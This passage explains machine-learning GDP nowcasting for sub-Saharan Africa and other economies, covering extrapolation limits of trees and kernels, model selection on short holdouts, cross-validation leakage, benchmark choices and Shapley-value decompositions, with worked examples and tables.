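Support vector regression with a linear kernel extrapolates as a regression line does. With a radial kernel, extrapolation depends on the kernel width σ. The new PMI of 37 is 7 points from the nearest past reading. If σ is 3, the similarity between the two readings is only 0.07 and the prediction falls back toward the model's constant term, so an even lower PMI would produce a more normal nowcast. If σ is 10, the similarity is 0.78 and the model continues the trend some way beyond the past readings.

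In the second quarter of 2020, sub-Saharan Africa's GDP was 8.5 percent lower than a year earlier, and training data that ended in 2019 contained no similar fall. Kenya's GDP, for example, grew in every quarter from 2011 to 2019, so a random forest trained on those years could not have predicted a decline, whatever happened to mobile payments or imports.

Even with a crisis quarter in its training set, a tree-based model can underestimate an identical crisis. Suppose growth was −6 percent in one quarter and 1 and 2 percent in the two most similar quarters. A tree that needs at least three quarters in each group averages them and predicts −1 percent for an identical crisis. This may be one reason why Barhoumi and colleagues' boosted trees put Nigeria's contraction in the second quarter of 2020 at about 2 percent when it was about 6, although the researchers suggest that the indicators themselves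 understated the damage.

In a test relevant to this limit, Buell and colleagues fitted each model to the non-recession quarters and measured its RMSE, in percentage points, on the recession quarters.

| Model | South Africa | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 1.65 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Support vector regression | 1.54 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Random forest | 1.98 | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| XGBoost | 1.63 | 0.75 | 1.06 |

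They conclude that the elastic net and support vector regression predict recessions better than the tree-based models. Their figures support this only for South Africa, where the random forest did worst and support vector regression did best. XGBoost had the lowest error in Kenya and Nigeria, and the random forest beat the elastic net in both. These were mild episodes. Kenya's "recession" was five quarters of slower growth in 2016–17, so a model could do well without predicting anything far outside its training data.

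### Tests on British data in 2020

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested whether a model's ability to extrapolate helped during the pandemic. They forecast 12 British series one to three months ahead from 2008 to late 2020, using 112 monthly British indicators and 19 American ones, and re-estimated every model each month.

One of their models, the macroeconomic random forest, fits a linear regression inside each group of a tree instead of taking the average. In the oil exporter's group with a PMI below 50, growth was 0, −1 and −2 percent at readings of 48, 46 and 44. On a line through these points, growth falls by half a percentage point for each point the PMI drops. At a PMI of 37, the line predicts growth of −5.5 percent, while the average predicts −1 percent.

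The table shows mean squared errors one month ahead, divided by those of an autoregressive model, so values below one mean smaller errors than that model's. In 2020 hours worked collapsed and then rebounded, while housing prices in the retail price index hardly fell.

| Model | Hours worked | Housing prices |
|---|---|---|
| Forest with a linear part (own past values) | 0.78 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Forest with a linear part (own past values and factors) | 0.69–0.72 | 45–106 |
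| Random forest | 1.36 | 9.8 |
| Boosted trees | 1.44 | 1.4 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.50 | 1.6 |
| Lasso | 1.64 | 20 |
| Ridge | 1.71 | 59 |

For hours worked, only the forests with a linear part beat the benchmark. A ratio of 0.7 means a typical error about 16 percent smaller than the benchmark's. The radial-kernel model did almost exactly as well as a forecast of no change (1.49), as would be expected if the new data were so unlike the past that the model predicted only its constant. The paper reports the same figures for hours worked for 2020 and 2011–2020, so one set is probably a copying error, but the pandemic months dominate the errors in both periods.

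The advantage did not extend beyond forecasts one month ahead. The forests with a linear part can predict a collapse, but they can also predict one that doesn't happen, and three months ahead their errors were 1.4 to 4.7 times the benchmark's. Boosted trees were slightly better than the benchmark at that horizon, with errors 0.94 times as large.

Housing prices show how large the resulting errors can be. The British data contained one earlier recession, that of 2008–09, when housing prices fell along with output. Models that relied on many indicators predicted another fall in 2020, but prices did not fall. The forests whose linear part included factors had errors up to 106 times the benchmark's, while those that used only the series' own past did well. The limit on ordinary trees also protected against large errors here, and boosted trees came close to the benchmark.

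African samples pose the same risk. Nigeria's data for 2011–2019 include one recession, which followed a fall in oil prices. A flexible model trained on those years would tend to predict similar damage from any later fall in oil prices, whether or not shops were closed at the same time.

### Mixed-frequency models in the pandemic

In *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs*, Huber, Koop and colleagues (2020) tested nonlinear models on GDP itself, nowcasting quarterly growth in Germany, Spain, France and Italy. Their vector autoregression combines monthly and quarterly data and uses sums of 250 small trees in place of linear equations. The data began in 2005 and covered only six series, including industrial production, car registrations and a PMI. Each nowcast used only figures published by the date of the nowcast.

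A single tree for Germany shows how the method handles a shock. With data up to 2019, the tree first split the sample by past GDP growth. When Huber and colleagues added the first half of 2020, the first split became whether industrial production had fallen by more than about 17 percent. The six pandemic months went into one branch, and the rest of the tree stayed the same. The new split works much like a COVID-19 dummy, except that the algorithm finds the threshold itself, which it can do only once the sample includes pandemic data.

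The table compares the RMSE of nowcasts made in the third month of each quarter, starting in 2011.

| Country | Trees, to 2019 | Linear model, to 2019 | Trees, to mid-2020 | Linear model, to mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Spain | 0.35 | 0.40 | 2.81 | 2.96 |
| France | 0.31 | 0.30 | 2.06 | 1.50 |
| Italy | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.76 | 1.56 |

Across the three months of the quarter, the trees had the lower error in 10 of 12 comparisons up to 2019, but in only 4 of 12 once the sample included 2020. Huber and colleagues still report large gains in the pandemic because they also score the whole range of outcomes each model predicts. The trees did better in all 12 comparisons on that measure. A group with only one or two quarters gives little information about average growth, so the model widens its range. The trees were therefore better at showing that a nowcast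 was uncertain, but their nowcasts were usually no closer to the actual figure.

They also added two series that existed only from 2020, new COVID-19 cases and Google's mobility data, and set both to zero for earlier years. This improved the predicted ranges in all four countries in March, April and May 2020.

More indicators did not necessarily improve accuracy. *Hierarchical Regularizers for Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregressions* (2021) compares penalized models of US growth with 22, 55 and 91 series over the ten quarters from early 2019 to mid-2021. With two months of a quarter's data, the 55-series model had about half the error of the 22-series model, but its error more than doubled when the third month's data came in. The 22-series model was then the most accurate, and the mean squared errors of the larger models were 2.6 and 2.7 times as high.

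### Evidence from Singapore

*Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) compared most of these methods for Singapore, a small, open economy, using about 70 variables from 1990 to mid-2023. This period covers 134 quarters, more than three times as many as most African countries have. Penalized linear models, methods that condense indicators into a few components, and neural networks typically cut errors by 40 to 60 percent compared with a random walk, an autoregressive model and a factor model. The study also tested random forests and XGBoost but does not single them out for such gains.

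Attolico's review of the wider literature finds that when samples are short, shocks last and data are noisy, even the most flexible methods may do no better than an autoregressive model or a random walk. It also finds that no type of model is best in all conditions.

### Pretrained models for small tables

A newer approach is to train a model in advance on other data. TabPFN, a neural network for small tables, was trained on millions of artificial datasets. Given a table of past quarters and a row for the current one, it returns a prediction without the usual fitting and tuning. Similar models exist for time series, many of them trained on large collections of real series.

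Pretraining on artificial tables could suit a country with 40 quarters of GDP, because the model learns general patterns, such as how noisy tables tend to behave, from outside the sample. The IMF's pooled model for countries without quarterly GDP also uses outside data, but that data is other economies' growth, which is more relevant to nowcasting GDP. A model can't learn from artificial tables how far Kenya's GDP falls in a lockdown.

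Neither IMF project used a pretrained model, and the Kenyan model of 2026 estimates its parameters from Kenyan data alone, so none of them shows how well pretrained models work for African GDP. Attolico's 2025 review does not include pretrained models among the methods it compares. Anyone testing one on the pandemic would first have to check its training data. If a time-series model was trained on real data from 2020, it has already been fitted to the crash in other countries' figures, so its nowcasts for that year would look better than those a forecaster could have produced at the time.

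## Choosing a model by its error on held-out quarters

Theory does not settle which of these algorithms will work best for a given country, so Barhoumi and colleagues test more than 30 types of model for each country. They fit the models to the same predictors, compare the predictions for the most recent quarters with official GDP growth, and normally keep the model with the lowest RMSE. They call this "horseracing".

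### How the contest works

The contest has four steps:

1. The team sets aside the last 5 to 15 percent of the data as the holdout set.
2. It tunes each model by cross-validation. It splits the training data at random into three groups, called folds, fits the model to two of them and measures the RMSE on the third. Each fold takes a turn as the test, and the average of the three RMSEs is the score for one choice of hyperparameters. The team keeps the choice with the lowest score.
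3. It uses every tuned model to predict growth in the holdout set and compares the RMSEs.
4. It re-estimates the winner on the whole sample and uses it for the nowcast.

The candidates include 17 types of model, from OLS and the elastic net to three kernel methods with three kernels each. Variants that first select a subset of the predictors would bring the total to 34. Another option combines the predictions of the other models.

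Barhoumi and colleagues considered the mean absolute error as an alternative to the RMSE. It penalizes large errors less but is less convenient mathematically. The choice can matter a great deal when the holdout set includes a crisis.

The team reports the RMSE of the winner and three benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Nigeria | Botswana |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 2.3 (boosted trees) | 2.4 (support vector machine) |
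| OLS | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Random walk | 4.6 | 13.4 |
| AR(1) | 4.6 | 12.9 |

The best model's error was half the random walk's in Nigeria and less than a fifth of it in Botswana. Nigeria's runners-up were a random forest and OLS with variable selection, which is still a linear regression but with fewer predictors. OLS without selection had ten or more predictors and did worse than a random walk, so much of the improvement may have come from dropping predictors rather than from using trees. Barhoumi and colleagues give no RMSE for the runners-up, so it is unclear how much the boosted trees added.

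### Thirty models and four quarters

Ten percent of ten years is four quarters. With so few, a model can win by luck.

Suppose that 30 models are equally good. Each has a true RMSE of 3 percentage points, and their errors are normally distributed and independent of one another. Any one model has about a 2 percent chance of scoring 1.0 or less over four quarters, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is almost a half. The typical winning score therefore depends heavily on the length of the holdout set:

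| Quarters in the holdout set | Typical best score of 30 models with a true RMSE of 3 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 2.3 |

The winner looks three times as accurate as it is over four quarters, and it would still look somewhat too good over 40.

Real models use the same indicators and miss the same surprises, so their errors are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. If all 30 made identical errors, choosing the best would gain nothing. If the errors were independent, which is the upper limit, Nigeria's winning score of 2.3 could come from 30 equally accurate models with a true RMSE of 6.8. The winner's true RMSE is probably between 2.3 and 6.8, and four quarters are too few to narrow that range much.

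Luck also affects a comparison between just two models. If they are equally good and their errors are independent, the first has about a one in ten chance of an RMSE at most half that of the second over four quarters. The gap between the boosted trees and the random walk in Nigeria is this size.

The team's charts show rolling quarters. If the team also scored the models on rolling quarters, a year of holdout data would provide about 12 points instead of four. But neighboring points would share two of their three months, so the 12 points would contain little more information than the four official quarters.

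The bias arises because the same quarters are used both to choose the model and to report its accuracy. A separate set of later quarters, used only for the report, would remove it. But if the model were trained on only 32 of the 40 quarters, it would have even fewer examples of a crisis to learn from.

Botswana's holdout set very probably included the lockdown quarter, because a random walk's RMSE of 13.4 is hard to explain with ordinary quarters. The country's GDP fell by 24 percent in the second quarter of 2020, so a forecast of 3 percent growth would have missed by 27 points. That miss would give an RMSE of 13.5 over four quarters if the other three predictions were perfect. Barhoumi and colleagues then present a nowcast of the same quarter, which they made using GDP data only up to the first quarter. They did not use the second-quarter outcome to estimate the support vector machine's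 weights, but they probably did use it to choose that model, which a forecaster in July 2020 could not have done.

The charts in which the model's estimates follow growth closely from 2011 onward are weaker evidence than the holdout scores, because the model was fitted to most of the quarters they show.

### Benchmarks without new data

The random walk and AR(1) in both contests use GDP data from the training period only. Without new data, a random walk repeats the last figure in the training set for the whole holdout period. Here is an invented recovery, in which growth in the last training quarter was −6 percent:

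| Holdout quarter | Growth | Random walk without new data | Random walk updated each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −6 | 1 |
| RMSE | | 7.2 | 3.0 |

Updating more than halves the error. A forecaster in Nigeria would normally have the previous quarter's figure before the current quarter ended, since the publication lag there is about 56 days. The winning model was not re-estimated during the holdout period either, but it used new oil prices and business surveys every quarter.

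The handicap is smaller for an AR(1), and sometimes there is none. For example, an AR(1) that predicts 1.5 plus half of last quarter's growth has an RMSE of 1.9 in the same recovery without new data and 2.0 with it. Even without new data, its predictions move back toward average growth of 3 percent, which happens to suit a recovery. In a slump that lasted a year, they would move back too soon.

Barhoumi and colleagues tuned the machine-learning models to avoid overfitting, but OLS has no hyperparameters to tune and used every predictor. Its RMSE of 8.3 shows that a regression on so many predictors was a poor choice for Nigeria. A regression on the oil price and one business survey would have been a fairer test of whether Nigeria needed a more complicated model.

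### Random folds mix past and future

Random folds suit data whose order does not matter, such as a sample of patients, but the order of quarterly GDP growth figures does matter. A model that the team tests on the third quarter of 2015 may have been fitted to the second and fourth quarters of that year. When 36 quarters are split at random into three folds, the fitting data include at least one neighboring quarter about nine times in ten.

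Year-on-year growth makes this worse, because adjacent growth rates share three of their four quarterly changes. If quarterly changes are unrelated and equally variable, adjacent growth rates have a correlation of 0.75. With σ as the standard deviation of growth, the typical error in predicting a quarter is then:

- from the quarter before: σ × √(1 − 0.75²) = 0.66σ
- from the quarters before and after: 0.50σ

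Knowing the next quarter's growth cuts the error by about 25%, but no forecaster can know it. A model can benefit from next-quarter growth even if past growth is not among its predictors. For example, an exchange rate that falls almost every year indicates the approximate year, so a decision tree can use it to group the test quarter with quarters close to it in time.

Cross-validation then favors settings that are too flexible, such as very small groups in a tree. In the model comparisons for Nigeria and Botswana, this problem affects only tuning. The holdout quarters come after the training quarters, so future information does not leak into the reported RMSEs this way.

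Forward chaining avoids the problem by always testing on later quarters than those used for training. However, the earliest tests use models fitted to only part of an already short sample.

### Three tests for South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria

Buell and colleagues score each model in three ways instead of using one holdout set.

For the **rolling score**, the team divides the sample into four consecutive blocks, fits a model to one block, tests it on the next, and averages the three resulting RMSEs. Each model is tested only on quarters that come after those it was fitted to, but the blocks are small. Kenya and Nigeria each have 35 quarters, so each model is fitted to about eight, with 142 predictors in Kenya's case.

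**The recession score** is the error on recession quarters given in the previous section. South Africa has 19 such quarters, Kenya has five and Nigeria has seven. The fitting data include years after each recession.

**The cross-validation score** uses five random folds, so it also mixes past and future.

The table gives the first and last of these scores, in percentage points. The voting model averages the predictions of the other four machine-learning models.

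| Model | South Africa, rolling | South Africa, cross-validation | Kenya, rolling | Kenya, cross-validation | Nigeria, rolling | Nigeria, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1.03 | 2.79 | 2.66 | 2.97 | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| Elastic net | 1.57 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Support vector regression | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
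| XGBoost | 1.24 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Voting | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The random forest has the lowest rolling score in all three countries. With only eight to 13 quarters to fit, a forest can do little more than predict growth close to its recent average, which is a good guess in calm years. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it has found useful relationships between indicators and GDP. South Africa's rolling test also omits the hardest period, the 2008–10 recession, because it falls within the first block, which the team used only for fitting.

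The cross-validation errors are probably too low. Buell and colleagues used cross-validation both to choose hyperparameters from a grid and to evaluate the models. If they reported the error of the chosen settings, it is low partly because those settings happened to suit the held-out quarters.

The recession scores supported Buell and colleagues' claim about linear models only in South Africa. Their other conclusion, that tree-based models do better outside recessions, fits the rolling scores better, although the elastic net beat XGBoost in Nigeria's cross-validation. Their list of the best models for each country is also hard to reconcile with their results. It names the elastic net as one of the two best for Kenya, where it has the highest error of the five machine-learning models on all three tests.

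The gap between OLS and the other models is large almost everywhere, but it overstates the value of machine learning. The OLS regression uses ten series, too many for a block of eight quarters. For South Africa, the OLS data start in 2011 and the other models' data in 2007, so their scores cover different quarters. South Africa was also the only test where OLS did well, with a lower rolling score than every model except the forest.

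A random walk or an AR(1) would have been a more useful benchmark, but the team included neither in these tests. The ARMA(1,1) in its factor-model test had an RMSE of 0.47 for Kenya, lower than any of the machine-learning scores for that country. The two tests cover different quarters, so this does not prove that the ARMA model was better, but it leaves real doubt about whether the 142 predictors helped.

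### Three test periods for Madagascar

Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana, who worked at Madagascar's finance ministry, used forward chaining and tested their models on up to 16 quarters. Their data cover 64 quarters, from 2007 to 2022. The ten indicators are electricity consumption, petroleum consumption, value-added tax, foreign direct investment, credit, current government spending, capital government spending, tourist arrivals, and the weights of exported and imported goods.

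They estimated the level of real GDP in billions of ariary, Madagascar's currency, at 2007 prices. They first rescaled the data using

scaled value = (value − median) ÷ (upper quartile − lower quartile)

An extreme quarter, such as one with a lockdown, barely changes the median or the quartiles, so it distorts scaling based on them less than scaling based on the mean and standard deviation.

The comparison included eight algorithms, an ensemble of the eight, and three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were OLS regressions, one on logarithms and one on the rescaled data. The third was an AR(4), which predicts growth from the previous four quarters' growth.

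For the longest test, they trained on 2007–2018. With five folds, forward chaining would work like this:

| Fold | Fitted to | Checked on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2007–2013 | 2014 |
| 2 | 2007–2014 | 2015 |
| 3 | 2007–2015 | 2016 |
| 4 | 2007–2016 | 2017 |
| 5 | 2007–2017 | 2018 |

The researchers chose the hyperparameters by their average error over the five folds, and then predicted 2019 to 2022. In two other versions, they extended the training data, one to the end of 2020 and the other to the end of 2021. The table gives the RMSE in billions of ariary for each test period.

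| Model | 2019–2022 | 2021–2022 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 197 | 202 | 161 |
| Lasso | 202 | 210 | 200 |
| Elastic net | 197 | 201 | 158 |
| Principal component regression | 331 | 216 | 163 |
| Random forest | 314 | 252 | 187 |
| Nearest neighbors | 333 | 422 | 327 |
| Support vector regression | 264 | 227 | 211 |
| XGBoost | 179 | 141 | 90 |
| Ensemble | 185 | 185 | 109 |
| AR(4) | 410 | 356 | 290 |
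| OLS, logarithms | 576 | 216 | 143 |
| OLS, rescaled data | 208 | 216 | 200 |

XGBoost had the lowest RMSE in all three periods, which is better evidence than a win over four quarters, although the periods overlap and all include 2022. A close fit to the training data can be misleading. The random forest's error was only 65 on the 2007–2018 training data, by far the lowest of the eight algorithms, but rose to 314 in the test. Random forests and nearest neighbors cannot predict a value above the highest one in the training data, which is a handicap when predicting the level of GDP in a growing economy.

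Ramaharo and Rasolofomanana's tables do not support their claim that machine-learning models had smaller errors than the econometric ones in all cases. In the longest test, OLS on rescaled data beat four of the eight algorithms. In 2022, OLS on logarithms beat seven of them, but it had the largest error of all in the longest test because its estimates for the second and third quarters of 2020 were far off.

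The researchers recommend the ensemble, but its scores are doubtful because it bases each model's weight on its mean squared error in the test period, which a forecaster would not know in advance. If the weights were inversely proportional to the mean squared errors in 2022, XGBoost would get 38 percent of the total, compared with 12.5 percent if all eight models counted equally. The researchers could have used the errors from forward chaining instead, which were available before the test began.

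The other reason is that the ensemble has the same RMSE, mean absolute error and mean percentage error for 2019–2022 as for 2021–2022. Since one period has 16 quarters and the other eight, this is almost certainly a copying error. The researchers' description of the ensemble's rank fits the numbers in both tables, so it does not show which period the repeated figures belong to. They also rank the ensemble ahead of every other model in 2022, but XGBoost had smaller errors on all three measures that year.

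Even the models with good scores make errors that are large for a policymaker. In the longest test, the ensemble's estimate of the level of GDP was off by 2.8 percent on average. If GDP actually grew by 4 percent, an error of that size would put estimated growth at about 1 or 7 percent.

### Stronger rivals and longer tests

Most of these studies compare many algorithms with a few simple benchmarks. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn instead tested 11 algorithms and four ensembles against seven econometric models that central banks and other forecasters use, for China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam. They divided each model's RMSE by that of an automatically chosen ARIMA model, which predicts growth from its past values.

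The econometric models usually won. The most reliable was the bridge model, which averages each monthly indicator over the quarter and then uses OLS:

growth = constant + weights × past growth + weights × quarterly averages of the indicators

It did well in all six countries. Lasso or the elastic net came first in India and Türkiye, and these two linear methods beat the more complex algorithms. The researchers attribute this to forests, boosted trees and neural networks overfitting short GDP series.

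In simulations with series of different lengths, lasso and the elastic net did best when the true relationship was linear and there were more than 100 quarters of data. With fewer quarters, the three-pass regression filter did best. This result is relevant to African countries with 40 quarters of data, but only one of the six case studies, Mauritius, is in the region. The bridge model also depends on the researcher, who chooses the indicators by judgment or by adding and dropping them one at a time.

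The bridge model closely resembles the OLS with variable selection that ranked near the top in Nigeria. The two results suggest that such comparisons should routinely include a small regression on well-chosen indicators.

Random forests do perform best in some tests on longer series. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) compared methods on Dutch GDP from 1992 to 2018. The random forest gave the most accurate forecasts and nowcasts on average, while a dynamic factor model gave the best estimates for quarters that had already ended. The sample has 108 quarters and stops before the pandemic, so it does not show how a forest would perform with 40 quarters of data or during a lockdown.

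The South African Reserve Bank compared its suite of models with market analysts and its own forecasters, who are harder to beat than a random walk because they know about strikes, power cuts and new taxes before these appear in the indicators. It also tested the models on data vintages, since a test on today's data gives a model revised figures that no one had when the quarter ended. Barhoumi and colleagues report neither kind of test, so their RMSEs could be lower than a forecaster would have achieved at the time.

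The Czech National Bank has compared a random forest with its own economists in live GDP forecasts since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). Both forecasts use the same data and are made on the same day. The forest averages 1,000 small models without human intervention, while the economists combine all the bank's models with their own judgment. The average error was 0.22 percentage points for the forest and 0.21 for the economists.

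Aleš Michl, governor of the Czech National Bank, presented the results in a lecture at Kyoto University on 13 November 2026, according to the bank's *Governor’s speeches and interviews*. The Bank for International Settlements published the speech six days later. Michl said that the machine alone was already as good as economists using all their models, and that he expected it to become better soon.

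A live test rules out several of the faults described above, because the forecasters cannot choose a model after seeing the outcome, use revised data or learn from later quarters. But it is slow, with at most 15 quarters between the start of 2023 and the autumn of 2026, none of them like the spring of 2020. A gap of 0.01 points over so few quarters does not show which side is better. The economists' forecasts may also draw on the forest, if it is among the models they combine. The results cannot be applied directly to Nigeria or Kenya, because the bank has dozens of indicators, including weekly data on electricity use and truck traffic.

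*Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas* (Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca, 2026) bases its nowcast on the whole distribution of results from many models instead of choosing one. The models combine more than 300 variables with 11 econometric and machine-learning estimators, and differ in their variables and specification. This approach suits a small economy with short data series, where a model's ranking over a few quarters is mostly luck. If 30 models give estimates between −1 and 4 percent, a finance ministry can see that the indicators do not settle whether the economy is shrinking, which it could not see from the best-ranked model alone. A narrow range is less informative, because models fitted to the same calm years can all be wrong in the same direction.

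## Combining country estimates and explaining a nowcast

After choosing the best-performing model, Barhoumi and colleagues refit it to the whole sample, including the holdout quarters, and use this version for the nowcast. If Nigeria's sample ran from early 2011 to mid-2021, a 90 percent training set ended with the lockdown quarter and the holdout set contained the recovery. Refitting lets the model learn from that recovery before it nowcasts the next quarter. However, it leaves no unused quarters for testing the refitted model, so the RMSE of 2.3 points for Nigeria applies to the model before refitting.

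The IMF still uses this approach. In *Nowcasting GCC GDP*, Polo, Rollinson and colleagues (2025) fit models for six Gulf states to data up to early 2023, test them on the next seven quarters and re-estimate the best one on all the data.

### Monthly updates

Each month the economist feeds the latest indicators into the model and nowcasts the rolling quarter that has just ended. In their September 2020 draft, Barhoumi and colleagues estimated the region's growth at −2.1 percent for April to June and −1.2 percent for May to July.

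The two periods share May and June. Growth in a rolling quarter is roughly the average of its three monthly growth rates, so

change in the nowcast ≈ (July growth − April growth) ÷ 3

The nowcast rose by 0.9 points, which implies that year-on-year growth was about 2.7 points higher in July than in April. It does not show whether July was better than June. The draft projects that activity picked up in July after falling for four months in a row, but that conclusion needs estimates for single months.

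### From countries to the region

The 2020 draft combined the growth of 11 countries into one series and nowcast it with a single model. By 2022, Barhoumi and colleagues were separately nowcasting South Africa, Nigeria, Angola and a group of eight countries: Botswana, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Namibia and Tanzania. A separate model for Angola can give oil a larger role than the South African model does.

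The team weights the four nowcasts by GDP at purchasing power parity, which values output at comparable prices in every country. Poorer countries, where prices are usually lower, count for more this way than they would at market exchange rates. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Economy | Weight | Nowcast (percent) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 0.3 | −10 | −3.0 |
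| Nigeria | 0.3 | −5 | −1.5 |
| Angola | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |
| Group of eight | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| **Region** | 1.0 | | **−4.3** |

Combining country nowcasts into a regional figure can reduce the error. If each of the four country nowcasts has a typical error of 2 points and the errors are unrelated, the regional figure has a typical error of about 1.1 points. If all four errors are in the same direction, the typical error stays at 2 points. This was a risk in 2020, when lockdowns hit many countries at once.

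All 11 countries have quarterly GDP data from at least the start of 2010. For countries missing figures for the first quarter of 2021, the team assumed the same growth as in the last available quarter, so the "actual" regional growth for the first quarter of 2021 is partly assumed.

The team leaves out the region's other 34 countries and mentions only Ethiopia, because it has no quarterly GDP. On the list of 45 countries compiled by Akbal and colleagues, 19 others have the same problem, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Madagascar and Zimbabwe. The remaining 14, including Uganda, Senegal, Rwanda and Zambia, had quarterly figures by 2023.

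Letting 11 countries represent the region assumes that the others, which produce about a quarter of its GDP, grow at the same rate. The resulting error is

growth of the 11 − growth of the region = 0.25 × (growth of the 11 − growth of the others)

If the others grow 4 points faster, the estimate is 1 point too low. This can happen even in good years. Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Rwanda are among the economies that the IMF singled out for growth above 6 percent (Owuor, 2026, *IMF warns Sub-Saharan Africa’s recovery at risk from global shocks*), but of these four, only Côte d'Ivoire is one of the 11.

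### Shapley values

A finance ministry that receives a nowcast will want to know what is behind it. In a linear model the weights answer that question, but boosted trees have no weights to look up. Barhoumi and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the predictors, and the payoff is the gap between the nowcast and the sample average. For predictor j, the Shapley value is

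φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! ÷ p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where p is the number of predictors and the sum runs over every set S of predictors that does not include j. |S| is the number of predictors in the set, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the values of the predictors in S are known. The formula adds the predictors one at a time, records how much j changes the prediction when it joins, and averages the result over every possible order.

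The invented oil exporter from the discussion of decision trees has two predictors, so the calculation can be done by hand. Its tree predicts −1 percent if the PMI is below 50. Otherwise, it predicts 4 percent if oil costs less than 85 dollars and 7 percent if it costs more. In quarter 1, the PMI is 55 and oil costs 110 dollars, so the tree predicts 7 percent. To find v(S), an economist holds the known predictor at its quarter 1 value and gives the other its value from each of the eight quarters in turn.

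| Known predictors | Calculation | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average of the eight predictions | 2.875 |
| PMI | Oil cost 85 dollars or more in three of eight quarters: (3 × 7 + 5 × 4) ÷ 8 | 5.125 |
| Oil price | The PMI was 50 or more in five of eight quarters: (5 × 7 − 3 × 1) ÷ 8 | 4 |
| Both | Prediction for quarter 1 | 7 |

The PMI adds 2.25 points if it comes first (5.125 − 2.875) and 3 points if it comes after the oil price (7 − 4). Oil adds 1.125 points if it comes first and 1.875 if it comes second. The Shapley values are the averages:

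- PMI: (2.25 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.625
- Oil price: (1.125 + 1.875) ÷ 2 = 1.5

They add up to 4.125, the difference between the prediction of 7 and the average of 2.875. In a linear model with v(S) calculated this way, the formula reduces to the predictor's weight times its deviation from its average.

The number of sets of predictors doubles with each one added, so 14 predictors give 16,384 sets. Akbal and colleagues use a software package that includes a faster method for tree models.

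### Nigeria in the third quarter of 2021

Barhoumi and colleagues use Shapley values to explain a nowcast of 4.3 percent for Nigeria:

| Item | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average growth over the sample | 2.5 |
| South African share prices | +0.8 |
| Nigeria's PMI | +0.3 |
| Kenya's PMI | −0.2 |
| COVID-19 dummy | −0.2 |
| All other predictors | +1.1 |
| **Nowcast** | **4.3** |

The paper discusses only the four predictors named in the table, which bring the total to 3.2 percent. The remaining 1.1 points, calculated by subtraction, are larger than any single named contribution, so the text leaves out a large part of the explanation. The other predictors in the paper's chart include industrial materials prices, the PMIs of Ghana and China, India's exports to Nigeria and South African vehicle sales.

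The draft's chart breaks down the whole nowcast for the region in May to July 2020. Average growth was 3.2 percent, and the indicators' contributions lowered it by 4.4 points to −1.2 percent. South African business conditions, South African vehicle sales, Nigeria's PMI, oil prices and a combined group of other indicators each lowered the nowcast by between 0.5 and 1.4 points.

Shapley values can also show why a nowcast changed. Akbal and colleagues subtract each variable's contribution in the previous quarter from its current contribution. Their nowcast for Sierra Leone rose from 2.8 percent in the second quarter of 2022 to 4.2 percent in the third. Estimated seaborne imports, consumer prices and the exchange rate raised it, while private credit, broad money and bank deposits lowered it. This breakdown is useful for a country without quarterly GDP because an economist who knows the country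 can check whether it is plausible.

### Why contributions are not causes

Barhoumi and colleagues suggest that Johannesburg share prices reflect financial conditions across the region, which affect both South Africa and Nigeria. The 0.8 points that rising share prices added to Nigeria's nowcast are therefore not an estimate of how much they raised its growth. If South Africa's government had pushed up share prices by buying shares, the model's nowcast for Nigeria would have risen, but Nigeria's output probably would not have.

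The dummy's −0.2 covers only what the model did not attribute to other predictors, so it does not measure the pandemic's effect on Nigeria. Some of the pandemic's damage may be attributed to Kenya's PMI, for example. Year-on-year growth in 2021 was high because output had been low in 2020. None of the predictors the paper names measures this base effect directly, so the model can only attribute it to whichever series rose at the same time.

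Causation can also run from GDP to the indicator. Akbal and colleagues give the example of private credit, which can raise growth by supporting demand but also expands when incomes rise. The right policy depends on which effect is stronger, and Shapley values cannot show that.

The sign of a contribution is also easy to misread. Polo and colleagues point out that the contribution of broad money can be negative even when the money supply has not fallen. The model may have lowered its nowcast because money grew quickly, if fast money growth came before past slowdowns.

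### When indicators move together

The result also depends on how the economist calculates v(S) when predictors are correlated. Suppose the PMIs of Kenya and Ghana always have the same reading, and a model uses only Kenya's:

nowcast = 2.5 + 0.2 × (Kenya's PMI − 50)

Both PMIs fall to 45, so the nowcast is 1.5 percent, 1 point below average. There are two common ways to divide that point:

| Method | What happens to the unknown predictor | Kenya's PMI | Ghana's PMI |
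|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal (or interventional) | Takes values from the whole sample | −1 | 0 |
| Conditional | Takes values that are likely given the known predictor | −0.5 | −0.5 |

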